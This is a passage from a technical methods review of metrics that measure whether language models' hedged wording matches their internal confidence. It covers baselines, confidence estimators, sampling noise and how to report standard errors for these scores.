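A model that described every answer as unlikely would score higher than 39 of the 40 results in the 2024 experiment by Yona and colleagues, and a model that added "probably" to every answer would score higher than all 40.

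In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found that asking models to express uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, and that the wording of the request made little difference. Adding "probably" to every answer of a model that never hedges would raise cMFG by 0.21. Some of the published gains may come from models hedging more in general rather than hedging when they are less confident.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in their work on metacognitive feedback, note that faithfulness metrics don't penalise a model for repeating a hedge, and that reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied. They therefore train the model to report its confidence as a number, and another model then turns the numbers into words.

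### The 0.5 baseline

Yona and colleagues introduced 0.5 as a baseline for cMFG in 2024. They describe it as the score of two strategies that ignore confidence: always answering decisively, and answering "at a random level of decisiveness". The formula confirms the value for always answering decisively. For random wording with mean decisiveness m and variance v, it becomes

cMFG = ½ + m − m² − v

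If every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely, m is ½ and v is 1/12, so the score is 2/3. Random wording scores 0.5 only if every answer has D = 0 or D = 1, for example if a coin toss decides between them. The 2024 paper doesn't specify how it draws the random level, so it may assume something like the coin toss.

Their 2026 paper describes 0.5 as the score for a strategy of wording answers without regard to confidence. One such strategy does score 0.5, but others can score well above it, which a reader could easily miss from this description. The paper takes current models' scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as a sign of weak alignment, but scores in that range are also compatible with no alignment, or with wording that follows confidence closely but is too decisive throughout.

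This doesn't improve the result for the models that Yona and colleagues tested. Under the ordinary prompt, those models stated everything as fact, so 0.5 was the right baseline. For models that hedge, 0.5 is too low and makes their scores look better than they are.

If every bin has answers, an uninformative strategy can't score more than 0.75, apart from small effects of how confidences fall within the bins. A cMFG clearly above 0.75 is therefore evidence that a model tracks its confidence. The best model that Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned passes this test, with a score of 0.79 on PopQA.

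Mean decisiveness allows a sharper test. If a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence and has mean decisiveness m, its cMFG is at most ½ + m − m², because random variation in decisiveness only lowers the score. Such wording could have produced Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on PopQA, the best result from 2024, only if its mean decisiveness was between 0.28 and 0.72. Yona and colleagues describe the fall in mean decisiveness under their hedging prompts as slight, which suggests a mean well above 0.72. The 0.70 therefore probably reflects some tracking, consistent with the weak but visible correlation they plot for two of their best results.

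There is less evidence of this kind for the models in *MetaFaith*. Liu and colleagues report the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence for each of 16 models, and only two are statistically distinguishable from zero. But these correlations compare averages over whole datasets, so they can show whether a model sounds less certain on tasks where it is less confident, but not whether it hedges on the answers it is less confident in within a task.

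### Fixed wording on a narrower range

The variant cMFG* averages only over the range from a model's lowest to its highest confidence (its support) and weights each bin by its width. Gani and colleagues proposed it so that a perfectly faithful model wouldn't lose points for never being unsure. The change also raises the scores of uninformative strategies.

If the support runs from a to b, a model that states everything as fact has F = C, so it scores the midpoint, (a + b)/2. The best fixed decisiveness is also the midpoint. The average gap is then (b − a)/4, so the score is 1 − (b − a)/4.

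| Support | Always D = 1 | Best fixed D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Model E never hedges and has confidence values of 0.7 and 0.9. If each value stands for a band 0.2 wide, the model belongs in the fourth row. It scores 0.80, and it could reach 0.90 by wording every answer at D = 0.8. A model can therefore get a cMFG* of 0.80 by tracking its confidence quite well on a wide support or by not tracking it at all on a narrow one.

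For long traces, the column for D = 1 is more reliable than the column for the best fixed D. A model that always writes with D = 1 never sounds less sure than it is, so F(T) equals the trace's mean confidence, however much confidence varies between steps. The best fixed D may score less than the table shows. For example, if half the steps of a trace have C = 0 and half have C = 1, the mean confidence is 0.5, but wording every step at D = 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.5 at each one.

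Gani and colleagues describe the cMFG* scores of their reasoning models, which are mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, as a sign of moderate ability to match wording to confidence. With one-step answers, some fixed hedge would score at least 0.75 on any support. With long traces the comparison is less certain, but the same paper also reports a direct measure of tracking. The researchers computed the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence and averaged it over prompts, tasks and models. With confidence from resampling, the correlation between traces was only 0.104, although cMFG* under the ordinary prompt was between 0.648 and 0.712. With confidence from token probabilities, the correlation was 0.631 and cMFG* was between 0.742 and 0.793. So a difference of about 0.1 in cMFG* went with a change from almost no tracking to a fairly strong relationship. (Noise in the resampling estimate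 may account for part of the low correlation.)

### Level and tracking

A model's wording can sound too sure or too hesitant overall. It can also track confidence poorly, meaning that its decisiveness doesn't rise and fall with the model's confidence. Both problems lower F, and you can't tell from a single score which problem lowered it.

Model C has good tracking and a poor level, because its wording follows its confidence but always sounds too sure. Its cMFG is 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 it would get on the same five confidence values by wording every answer at D = 0.5. (If confidence were spread continuously from 0 to 1, both approaches would score 0.75.) The gap is larger with the plain mean, MFG. Model C scores 0.70, but it would score 0.78 on the same answers by wording them all at D = 0.3.

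The next table compares seven wordings on the confidence values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, weighted equally. The last four columns show possible remedies.

| Wording | cMFG | Rank correlation | Slope of D on C | Skill | cMFG after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 | −1.08 | 0.50 |
| D = 0.5 | 0.76 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| D = 0.5 + 0.5C (Model C) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
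| D = 0.4 + 0.2C | 0.81 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| D = C − 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| D = 1 − C | 0.52 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.68 |
| D = C | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The wording D = 1 − C misleads readers because it is most decisive where the model's confidence is lowest, yet it scores slightly higher than stating every answer as fact. The wording D = 0.4 + 0.2C hardly distinguishes a near-certain answer from a wild guess, but it scores higher than Model C because its decisiveness stays near the middle of the scale.

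### Correlation, slope and skill

Rank correlation measures only whether more confident answers get more decisive wording. It is 1 for Model C, and it would also be 1 if decisiveness rose from 0.98 to 0.99 over the whole range of confidence, a difference no reader would notice. It is undefined for a model that words every answer equally decisively, so a researcher who leaves out undefined cases would drop the models that fail most completely.

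The slope of D on C measures how much the wording changes when confidence does. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means that decisiveness has no linear relationship with confidence. Model C's slope of 0.5 means that its wording changes half as much as it should. The slope doesn't detect a constant offset, so it should be reported with the average signed gap. In the row for D = C − 0.1, for example, the slope is 1 even though decisiveness is always 0.1 below confidence.

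Random error in C also flattens the slope, particularly when the model's confidence spans a narrow range. Suppose a model's wording exactly matches the confidence that researchers would measure with unlimited further answers. If they estimate C from only 20 further answers, the slope would be about 0.91 when true confidences are evenly spread from 0 to 1, but about 0.65 when they are evenly spread from 0.6 to 1.0. A low slope for a model that is rarely unsure may therefore be due more to error in estimating C than to the model's wording.

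A skill score compares a result with the best that a fixed wording could do:

skill = (score − score of best fixed D) / (1 − score of best fixed D)

Weather forecasters do much the same with the Brier score, comparing a forecaster with someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model did no better than the best fixed hedge. Models A and B get −1.08 and Model E gets −1.00, so skill makes it much harder for a confident model to score as faithful by never hedging.

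However, skill doesn't measure tracking alone. Model C's skill is slightly negative even though its wording follows its confidence at every step, because the error in its overall level lowers its score more than its tracking raises it. Skill is also unstable when confidence spans a narrow range. If confidence lies between 0.9 and 1.0, the best fixed wording scores 0.975, so a model that tracks its confidence perfectly but always sounds 0.05 too hesitant would get a skill of −1.

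A researcher can also shuffle the model's decisiveness ratings randomly among its answers and recompute the score many times. Any fixed wording scores the same before and after. Model C's score drops from 0.75 to 0.67, which shows that its hedges are placed better than chance. The score for reversed wording rises from 0.52 to 0.68. This comparison measures tracking more directly than skill does, though the size of the drop still depends on how widely the model's wording varies.

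All these measures except rank correlation assume that the judge's scale applies to the model. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" for answers it is quite sure of. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility by ranking phrases by the model's confidence when it uses them. For 11 of 13 models, the order was fairly stable across datasets, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.68.

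Much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. The confidence values of different phrases were also close together. These models seem to hedge in roughly the right places, but their choice of hedge carries much less information. Even if a model used each hedge consistently on its own scale, this would be of limited use to readers, who would take "perhaps" in its ordinary sense.

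### What the reasoning-training comparison shows

As described earlier, a Qwen and a Llama model became much less decisive on SuperGPQA after further training on long reasoning traces. Gani and colleagues conclude that such training degrades faithfulness. They report these results for the same models on AIME, estimating confidence from hidden states:

| Model | Mean D | Mean C | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
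| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.914 |
| the same, trained on reasoning traces | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.819 |
| the same, trained on reasoning traces | 0.634 | 0.881 | 0.694 |

The figures are good evidence of a change in level, because both retrained models sound much less certain than before while their confidence is almost the same. The loss isn't caused by how cMFG* weights its bins, since the bounds derived earlier show that the Qwen model's plain mean also fell, from at least 0.917 before the training to at most 0.823 after it. When confidence is taken from token probabilities, cMFG* still fell, from 0.900 to 0.767 for Qwen and from 0.781 to 0.664 for Llama.

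The original Qwen model's 0.914 is weak evidence that it could express doubt, because it was confident of nearly everything and stated nearly everything as fact. It would also have scored 0.914 if it had worded every step at D = 0.974, with confidence constant within each trace and a support from 0.78 to 1.0. Without the support or a correlation for each version, we can't tell whether the original's wording tracked its confidence in the first place.

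We can't tell how well the retrained Qwen model tracks its confidence either. If it worded every step exactly 0.177 below its confidence, the difference between its two means, its tracking would be perfect and its MFG would be 0.823. If it instead worded every step at D = 0.75 and its confidence were always above that, it would not track its confidence at all, but its MFG would still be 0.823. The real model's cMFG* of 0.783 shows that its gaps are less regular than in either case, but not which case it resembles more.

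Gani and colleagues observe that the retrained models write with more hesitation and self-questioning, and that these markers don't correspond to lower internal confidence. Their evidence supports this well as a comparison between the two versions of each model. Finding out whether a retrained model is less confident of the steps where it hesitates would take a correlation or slope for each version. The two versions also write very different texts. The median length of Qwen's responses on AIME rose from about 900 tokens to 9,600, so the drop in mean decisiveness partly reflects kinds of sentence that the original model seldom wrote.

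The retrained Qwen model would have scored higher on the plain mean if it had removed all its hedges. With the same confidences and D = 1 throughout, its MFG would have been 0.927. Training the model to raise that score could therefore remove well-placed hedges as well as misplaced ones.

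## How the estimate of confidence changes the summary

Nobody can observe a model's intrinsic confidence directly, so every value of C is an estimate. A conditional summary such as cMFG uses this estimate both to assign each trace to a bin and as one of the two numbers whose difference gives F. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in three ways for the same traces, and both the scores and the ranking of their two main models changed with the method.

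### Resampling

The most common method, described in the first section, counts how many further answers contradict the original. Yona and colleagues use a judge model to identify the contradictions. For 100 answers, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the resulting confidence and values based on their own labels. Eikema and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge on 100 pairs of answers, and it was correct on 92% of them.

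Collecting more samples doesn't remove the judge's errors. If a judge were wrong 8% of the time in both directions, a claim that every further answer supported would have an average C of 0.92, so stating it as plain fact would score 0.92 instead of 1.

Resampling is harder for a long reasoning trace, because a new attempt has different steps in a different order. Gani and colleagues therefore give the model the question and everything it wrote before a given step, and sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens each. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and C is the share judged consistent.

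Resampling each step measures how stable that step is given the steps before it, which can differ a lot from how stable the answer is. Suppose a question has two readings that lead to different answers, and the model picks one at random in the first of ten steps and always follows it after that. The first step has C = 0.5 and the other nine have C = 1, so the average C over the trace is 0.95. Resampling the whole answer would give C = 0.5.

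Something similar may have happened with the story puzzle in the first section. QwQ-32B's three steps had a mean confidence of 1.000 but led to a wrong answer, while DeepSeek-R1-8B's 147 steps led to the right one with a mean confidence of 0.535. A long trace also has many points where several next moves are reasonable. A continuation that makes a different move may count against the original step even if the model is fully confident in what that step says.

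### Token probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, a method that uses these probabilities to rank and filter reasoning traces before a vote on the answer. Gani and colleagues adapt its score for a single token. They take the five most probable tokens at each position and compute

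c = −(1/5) × ( ln p₁ + … + ln p₅ )

They average c over the tokens in a step, divide by 8, and cap the result at 1.

When one token has most of the probability, the other four have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so c is high. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the others have 0.01 each, c is 3.69 and C is 0.46, so a C of 0.46 doesn't mean 46% certainty. For C to reach 1, the other four would need probabilities of about 0.00005 each.

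The lowest possible C is 0.20, when five tokens each have a probability of 0.2. If 20 tokens were equally likely, C would rise to 0.37, even though the next token would be less certain. Gani and colleagues say that higher values indicate greater certainty in the range of cases that DeepConf targets, which presumably excludes an even split among 20 tokens.

Token confidence also partly reflects wording. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, studied 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Confidence fell to between 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average at words such as "Wait", and took about 50 tokens to recover. The judge that rates decisiveness would probably rate such passages as hesitant. D and C could then fall together simply because the same words lower both.

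### Hidden states

The third method, RCC, comes from Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*. It uses hidden states, which are the model's internal numerical representations of each token. To calculate C for a step, a researcher does the following:

1. Compare each token in the previous step with every token in the current step, and convert the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
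2. Keep only the links whose weight reaches a threshold.
3. For each token in the previous step, add up the probabilities of the current tokens it is linked to, then average the totals that are above zero. The result is the step's local confidence, q.
4. Combine q with the previous step's confidence: C = 0.4q + 0.6 × (previous C).

A token's weights add up to 1, so with Mao and Venkat's threshold of 0.5, it can have only one link, except in an exact tie. Therefore, q is an average of the probabilities of selected tokens. The hidden states determine which tokens are selected, but the confidence values still come from token probabilities.

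Because of the last step, C lags behind sudden changes. If C and q have both been 0.9 for a while and q drops to 0.3, C falls only to 0.66. A model that immediately lowered its decisiveness to 0.3 would have a gap of 0.36, even though its wording matched its local confidence exactly.

### Correctness as a yardstick

Researchers usually compare confidence estimators by how well they predict right answers. Mao and Venkat report an ECE of 0.036 for RCC with Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, compared with 0.122 for agreement among sampled answers. After controlling for trace length, Mallappa found that DeepConf's score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

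These results don't settle which method best estimates intrinsic confidence. If a model is sure of many false things, an accurate estimate of its confidence should have a high ECE. An estimator that made this model look well calibrated would hide its overconfidence. Choosing an estimator for its low ECE would therefore bring factual calibration into a score that is supposed to exclude it.

Comparisons based on correctness can still show whether two estimators contain different information. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. In mathematics, it was 0.794 for agreement among eight samples and 0.814 for the model's stated confidence averaged over eight samples. An equal mix of the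 two reached 0.842 with only two samples. Each signal must therefore contain something that the other lacks. (*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) covers a wider range of methods, including probes of hidden states.)

### Different scores for the same traces

The table gives Gani and colleagues' averages over five datasets under the ordinary prompt.

| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
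|---|---|---|
| Mean decisiveness | 0.717 | 0.628 |
| Mean confidence, DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| Mean confidence, RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 |
| Mean confidence, resampling | 0.682 | 0.760 |
| cMFG*, DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| cMFG*, RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| cMFG*, resampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B scores higher with DeepConf and RCC, but QwQ-32B scores higher with resampling. QwQ-32B's lead is only 0.014 and comes mostly from LegalBench and MuSR (the story puzzles), so it may not mean much. Still, DeepSeek-R1-8B's lead depends on the estimator, so these results alone aren't enough to call it the more faithful model.

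The choice of confidence estimate can also change the direction of the mismatch. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-8B over-claims on average with RCC, as shown earlier, and with resampling. With DeepConf, it over-hedges on average, because its mean confidence is 0.909, above its mean decisiveness of 0.834. Its cMFG* is 0.788 with both DeepConf and RCC, so that score doesn't reveal the difference in direction.

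Whether a model's confidence appears to change can depend on the estimator. On SuperGPQA, the prompt that lists hedges with their confidence levels lowered the RCC estimate of QwQ-32B's mean confidence from 0.859 to 0.730, but changed the other two estimates by no more than 0.01.

The confidence estimates disagree even on a single text, the LegalBench trace from the first section, which has a mean decisiveness of 0.565. DeepConf gives a mean confidence of 0.676 and an F(T) of 0.870, RCC gives 0.726 and 0.747, and resampling gives 0.880 and 0.615. Partway through, the model writes that it is "uncertain", but its continuations mostly agree with what it wrote.

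Decisiveness also tracks some estimators more closely than others. Across traces, its rank correlation is much higher with DeepConf than with resampling, as the previous section showed. Across individual steps, the correlation is 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for resampling. Gani and colleagues attribute this to DeepConf tracking the local surface form of the text, which fits Mallappa's finding about words like "Wait". If they are right, a high score with DeepConf is weaker evidence that a model expresses its doubts faithfully.

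Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the estimator. Their results are compatible with this, but the three estimates would also disagree if they measured one signal on different scales and with different amounts of noise.

### The scale of the estimate

F is the difference between D and C, so it is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. For short answers, Yona and colleagues define D as a reader's probability, and the share of agreeing samples, which estimates C, is at least a proportion. DeepConf's scale depends on its divisor of 8, which Gani and colleagues chose after seeing the range of values in preliminary experiments.

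A divisor of 10 would lower every C by 20%, except where the cap at 1 applies. The table shows the effect on the LegalBench averages, ignoring the cap.

| | Mean D | Mean C (divisor 8) | Difference | Mean C (divisor 10) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.008 | 0.539 | 0.127 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.113 | 0.590 | 0.034 |

With a divisor of 8, the average confidence expressed in DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording is much closer to its average estimated confidence than QwQ-32B's is. With a divisor of 10, QwQ-32B's is closer. Their cMFG* scores, 0.793 and 0.772 with the published divisor, depend on the gap at each step, so their order wouldn't necessarily reverse too, but a lead of 0.021 could easily disappear.

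Changing the divisor doesn't change the order of the traces, so rank correlation stays the same unless the cap creates ties. The bins in cMFG* would also contain the same traces, and their widths would all shrink in proportion, so their weights wouldn't change. The score would change only because F does. With ordinary cMFG, traces would also move into lower bins.

For factual calibration, researchers can rescale confidence until it matches accuracy, but faithfulness has no such outside standard. Choosing the divisor that makes mean C equal mean D would hide any overall tendency to over-claim or over-hedge, which F is supposed to detect. Del and colleagues avoided the problem by using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence values. They point out that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

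*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a way to estimate confidence from token probabilities without a divisor. The model states its confidence as a decimal, and the researchers take the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0.". They use these probabilities to average the midpoints of the digits' ranges, so a model that puts 80% on 9 and 20% on 7 gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. The result is on a suitable scale, but it estimates the number the model would state. Comparing it with the model's wording would compare two expressions of confidence, both of which could misrepresent how stable the answer is.

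### Noise and the highest possible score

Resampling also introduces chance error, which can create a gap even when the wording is perfectly faithful. The table gives the expected gap in that case. True confidence here means the long-run share of further answers that would agree with the original.

| True confidence | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
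| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly faithful model can't be expected to score 1 unless it is completely certain of everything it says or completely unstable. Halving the expected gap between its score and 1 takes about four times as many samples.

Chance error lowers the MFG of faithful models the most. Model D, whose wording always matches its true confidence, would have an expected MFG of 0.913 with ten samples and 0.937 with 20. Model E has the same confidence values but never hedges. Its expected MFG would still be 0.82, because its F always equals the estimated confidence and errors in the two directions cancel out. With ten samples, chance error would reduce Model D's lead over Model E from 0.18 to about 0.09.

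If a model is usually sure, noise lowers its score more when confidence groups are weighted equally than when all answers are averaged. Suppose a perfectly faithful model is completely certain of 90% of its answers and has a true confidence of 0.5 in the rest. With ten samples, noise lowers the plain mean by 0.012. If we could separate the two groups and weight them equally, noise would lower the score by 0.062.

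Researchers can sort answers only by estimated confidence, and noise in the estimates puts many answers in the wrong bin. When an answer's true confidence is 0.5, the estimate is off by at least 0.2 in 34% of cases with 10 samples and in 12% with 20.

Using the same noisy estimate to sort and to score answers can also lower cMFG. Suppose a model has a true confidence of 0.7 in all 1,000 of its answers and words every one at D = 0.7. With ten samples, the estimates would run from about 0.2 to 1.0. MFG would be 0.89, close to the 0.888 we would expect from the table. But cMFG with ten bins, leaving out the empty one, would be 0.77, because the few answers with extreme estimates would count as much as the many with estimates near 0.7. The results would look like those of a model whose confidence varies widely but which always uses the same hedge. Sorting by one set of ten samples and scoring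 with another ten would give every bin an expected score of 0.89.

Sorting is less of a problem in long traces, because averaging confidence over 20 steps removes much of the noise and most traces end up in or near the right bin. But F(T) takes the absolute gap at every step before averaging, so gaps due to chance don't cancel out. If all 20 steps had a true confidence of 0.5 and wording that matched it, the expected F(T) would be only 0.877.

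DeepConf and RCC don't have this sampling error, because they use the probabilities of the trace as the model wrote it. Noise may therefore explain some of the difference between DeepSeek-R1-8B's 0.784 with DeepConf and its 0.660 with resampling. More samples can also make agreement more informative. In Del and colleagues' mathematics tasks, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight.

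### Errors in decisiveness ratings

D is an estimate too, and its errors can create gaps in the same way. In the first section, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.884 for short answers and 0.629 for longer texts. But correlation doesn't reflect differences in scale, so a judge that rated every text 0.1 too high could have a correlation of 1 and would still change F.

The mean squared errors that Gani and colleagues report, 0.019 for short answers and 0.038 for longer texts, are more useful here. Their square roots, about 0.14 and 0.19, give the typical size of an error in D. If we combine this error with the noise from ten samples, assuming that the two are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, a perfectly faithful step with a true confidence of 0.5 would have an expected gap of about 0.17 if the judge were as accurate as on short answers, or 0.20 if only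 as accurate as on longer texts. These estimates are rough because the longer texts weren't steps from reasoning traces and some of the measured error may reflect inconsistency in people's own ratings.

How researchers run the judge can matter as much as which model they use. Gani and colleagues also tested a cheaper judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. On short answers, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.436 when it rated one text per prompt and 0.827 when it rated 20 together. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the judge they chose, the correlation was almost the same either way.

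### The limit on sampled steps

Examining only 20 steps per trace seems to add little error to scores for a whole dataset. Gani and colleagues resampled up to 100 steps per trace, then repeatedly drew 20 of those steps and recalculated the scores. Mean confidence, mean faithfulness and cMFG* all stayed close to their values with the larger number of steps. This check doesn't measure the noise from using ten continuations per step, because that noise affects both sets of scores.

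The 20-step limit also gives more weight to the first and last steps of a long trace, because they are always included. In DeepSeek-R1-8B's 147-step attempt at the story puzzle, those two steps make up 10% of the average with resampling, compared with about 1.4% with DeepConf or RCC, which cover every step.

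## What a report should contain

To interpret a published faithfulness score, readers need to know how often the model was uncertain, how the researchers estimated its confidence, and what the score would have been if every answer had used the same hedge. The main papers report only some of this, and their main results tables give no standard errors.

### What the main papers report

The table shows how far three papers follow Gani and colleagues' advice to report MFG beside a conditional score.

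| | Yona and colleagues (2024) | Gani and colleagues (2026) | Liu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main summary | cMFG | cMFG* | cMFG* |
| MFG | defined, but not in the main results | in two smaller tables, for three models | not in the main results |
| Confidence distribution | mean confidence | mean confidence, and the share of traces in each band | scores by band, for PopQA |
| Evidence of tracking | scatter plots for two results | rank correlations, averaged over models | reliability diagrams for PopQA |
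| Standard errors in the main table | none | none | none |

None of the three papers puts MFG beside the conditional score in its main table, including the one that gives this advice. The smaller tables show why the extra column would be useful. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, with confidence taken from token probabilities, MFG and cMFG* are 0.786 and 0.785 on HLE, and 0.808 and 0.793 on LegalBench, so the weighting made little difference. Model A's scores of 0.806 and 0.50 would show that its high average depends on how rarely it is unsure.

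### How many answers a score rests on

Suppose a score is a weighted average over m bins. If bin k has weight wₖ and nₖ answers, and the scores within it have variance sₖ², the variance of the whole score is

w₁²s₁²/n₁ + w₂²s₂²/n₂ + … + wₘ²sₘ²/nₘ

and its standard error is the square root of that. If the scores vary equally in every bin, the result is as precise as a plain average over this many answers:

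effective number = 1 / ( w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂ + … + wₘ²/nₘ )

If the five bins have equal weight and the standard deviation is 0.2 in each, Model A's 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 228, because the 20 answers at C = 0.1 contribute 46% of the variance. Model C's 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of 862. The standard error of cMFG is 0.013 for Model A and 0.007 for Model C.

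Collecting more answers helps only if they fall in bins that have few answers. Another 180 answers at C = 0.1 would raise Model A's effective number from 228 to 386, but it would stay at 228 if they were at C = 0.9.

The variant cMFG* has the same problem. Gani and colleagues point out that its equal-mass bins are comparably reliable, but they still get unequal weights. Suppose Model A's answers were spread evenly within bands 0.2 wide. The lowest of ten equal-mass bins would then stretch from 0 to 0.6, so 100 answers would carry 60% of the weight. The effective number of answers would be about 259, hardly better than with cMFG.

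### Intervals when the bins depend on the data

The usual formula for the standard error of an average works for MFG. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. Conditional scores are complicated enough to justify it, because the number of answers in each bin changes from one sample to the next, and with cMFG* the edges of the bins change too.

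To bootstrap a conditional score from 1,000 traces, a researcher draws 1,000 times from those traces at random, allowing repeats, sorts the drawn traces into new bins and recalculates the score. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

The researcher should draw whole traces rather than single steps, because steps in the same trace tend to have similar scores. Suppose 1,000 traces have 20 scored steps each, step scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the scores of any two steps in the same trace have a correlation of 0.3. Treating the 20,000 steps as independent would give a standard error of 0.0021 for the mean score, when the correct value is 0.0055.

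Questions can be related in the same way. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. (*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same question, but in Miller's paper it comes from shared passages.) When questions share passages, the researcher should draw whole passages with all their questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly draws whole questions with all their paraphrases. Results for one question under several prompts should also stay together.

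Rebuilding the bins each time shows when a score depends on very few traces. Suppose a model states everything as fact, and 999 of its 1,000 traces have confidences spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.0, while the other has a confidence of 0.1. That one trace lowers cMFG* from 0.85 to 0.76, because the lowest bin then runs from 0.1 to about 0.73 and gets 70% of the weight.

About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave that trace out and give a score near 0.85, and the rest would give about 0.76 or slightly less, so the interval would cover both values. If the researcher kept the original bins, every result would be close to 0.76 and the score would look very precise.

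The bootstrap can't account for confidence levels missing from the evaluation set, because it resamples only from that set. It also doesn't account for errors that affect every trace alike, such as a judge that rates all wording 0.1 too high.

### Comparing two models or two prompts

When two models answer the same questions, it is usually more precise to compare them question by question than to compare their averages. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of their means and r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

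√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

With the same standard deviation of 0.2 at each confidence level, the standard errors of MFG are 0.0084 for Model A and 0.0076 for Model C. The difference between them has a standard error of 0.0113 if we ignore the pairing, and 0.0080 if r is 0.5. Pairing therefore halves the variance. (Miller says a third for a similar example, but his own formula gives a half.)

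A question may fall in different bins for the two models, so cMFG has no simple question-by-question difference. The researcher can still bootstrap the overall difference by resampling questions together with both models' traces, then recalculating both scores and their difference for each resample.

Miller expects models' scores on the same questions to be positively correlated, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. This may not hold for faithfulness. Suppose one model states everything as fact and another hedges everything heavily. The first scores well on questions where both are confident and badly where both are unsure, while the second does the opposite. Their scores are then negatively correlated, so pairing gives a larger standard error, which is still the right one to report.

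Miller also suggests sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In his example, with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. For short answers, this would often take little extra computation, because researchers already collect up to 20 further answers to estimate confidence. They could also score the wording of a few of those answers, comparing each with the rest.

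Some error bars in this literature measure how much a result depends on the set-up, which can be much larger or smaller than the sampling error. Gani and colleagues, for example, show standard errors across prompts, or across runs that combine different models and prompts. When confidence comes from resampling, QwQ-32B's cMFG* on HLE is 0.660 under all three prompts, so its standard error across prompts is zero to three decimal places, but a different 1,000 questions would almost certainly give a slightly different score. DeepSeek-R1-8B's mean decisiveness on LegalBench is 0.666, 0.626 and 0.754 under the same prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.038. If decisiveness had a standard deviation of 0.2 across traces, the sampling error for one prompt would be 0.006.

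Standard errors in model evaluations often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that they are 40 to 60% too small in typical pipelines, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. A good check is therefore to run the whole evaluation twice on the same model and see whether the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, as it should about 95% of the time.

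### Questions the model declines

Leaving out the questions a model declines to answer means that different prompts are scored on different questions. In Yona and colleagues' experiments, the share declined rose from about 1% under the ordinary prompt to 3% under the prompt to be less specific, 8% under the hedging prompt with examples and 10% under the hedging prompt without examples. The missing questions are probably not a random selection, because a model given an instruction about uncertainty seems most likely to decline questions where its confidence is lowest.

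The share of questions a model declines limits how much the missing scores could change its MFG. If a model declines 10% of the questions and has an MFG of 0.60 on the rest, its MFG over all the questions would be between 0.54 and 0.64.

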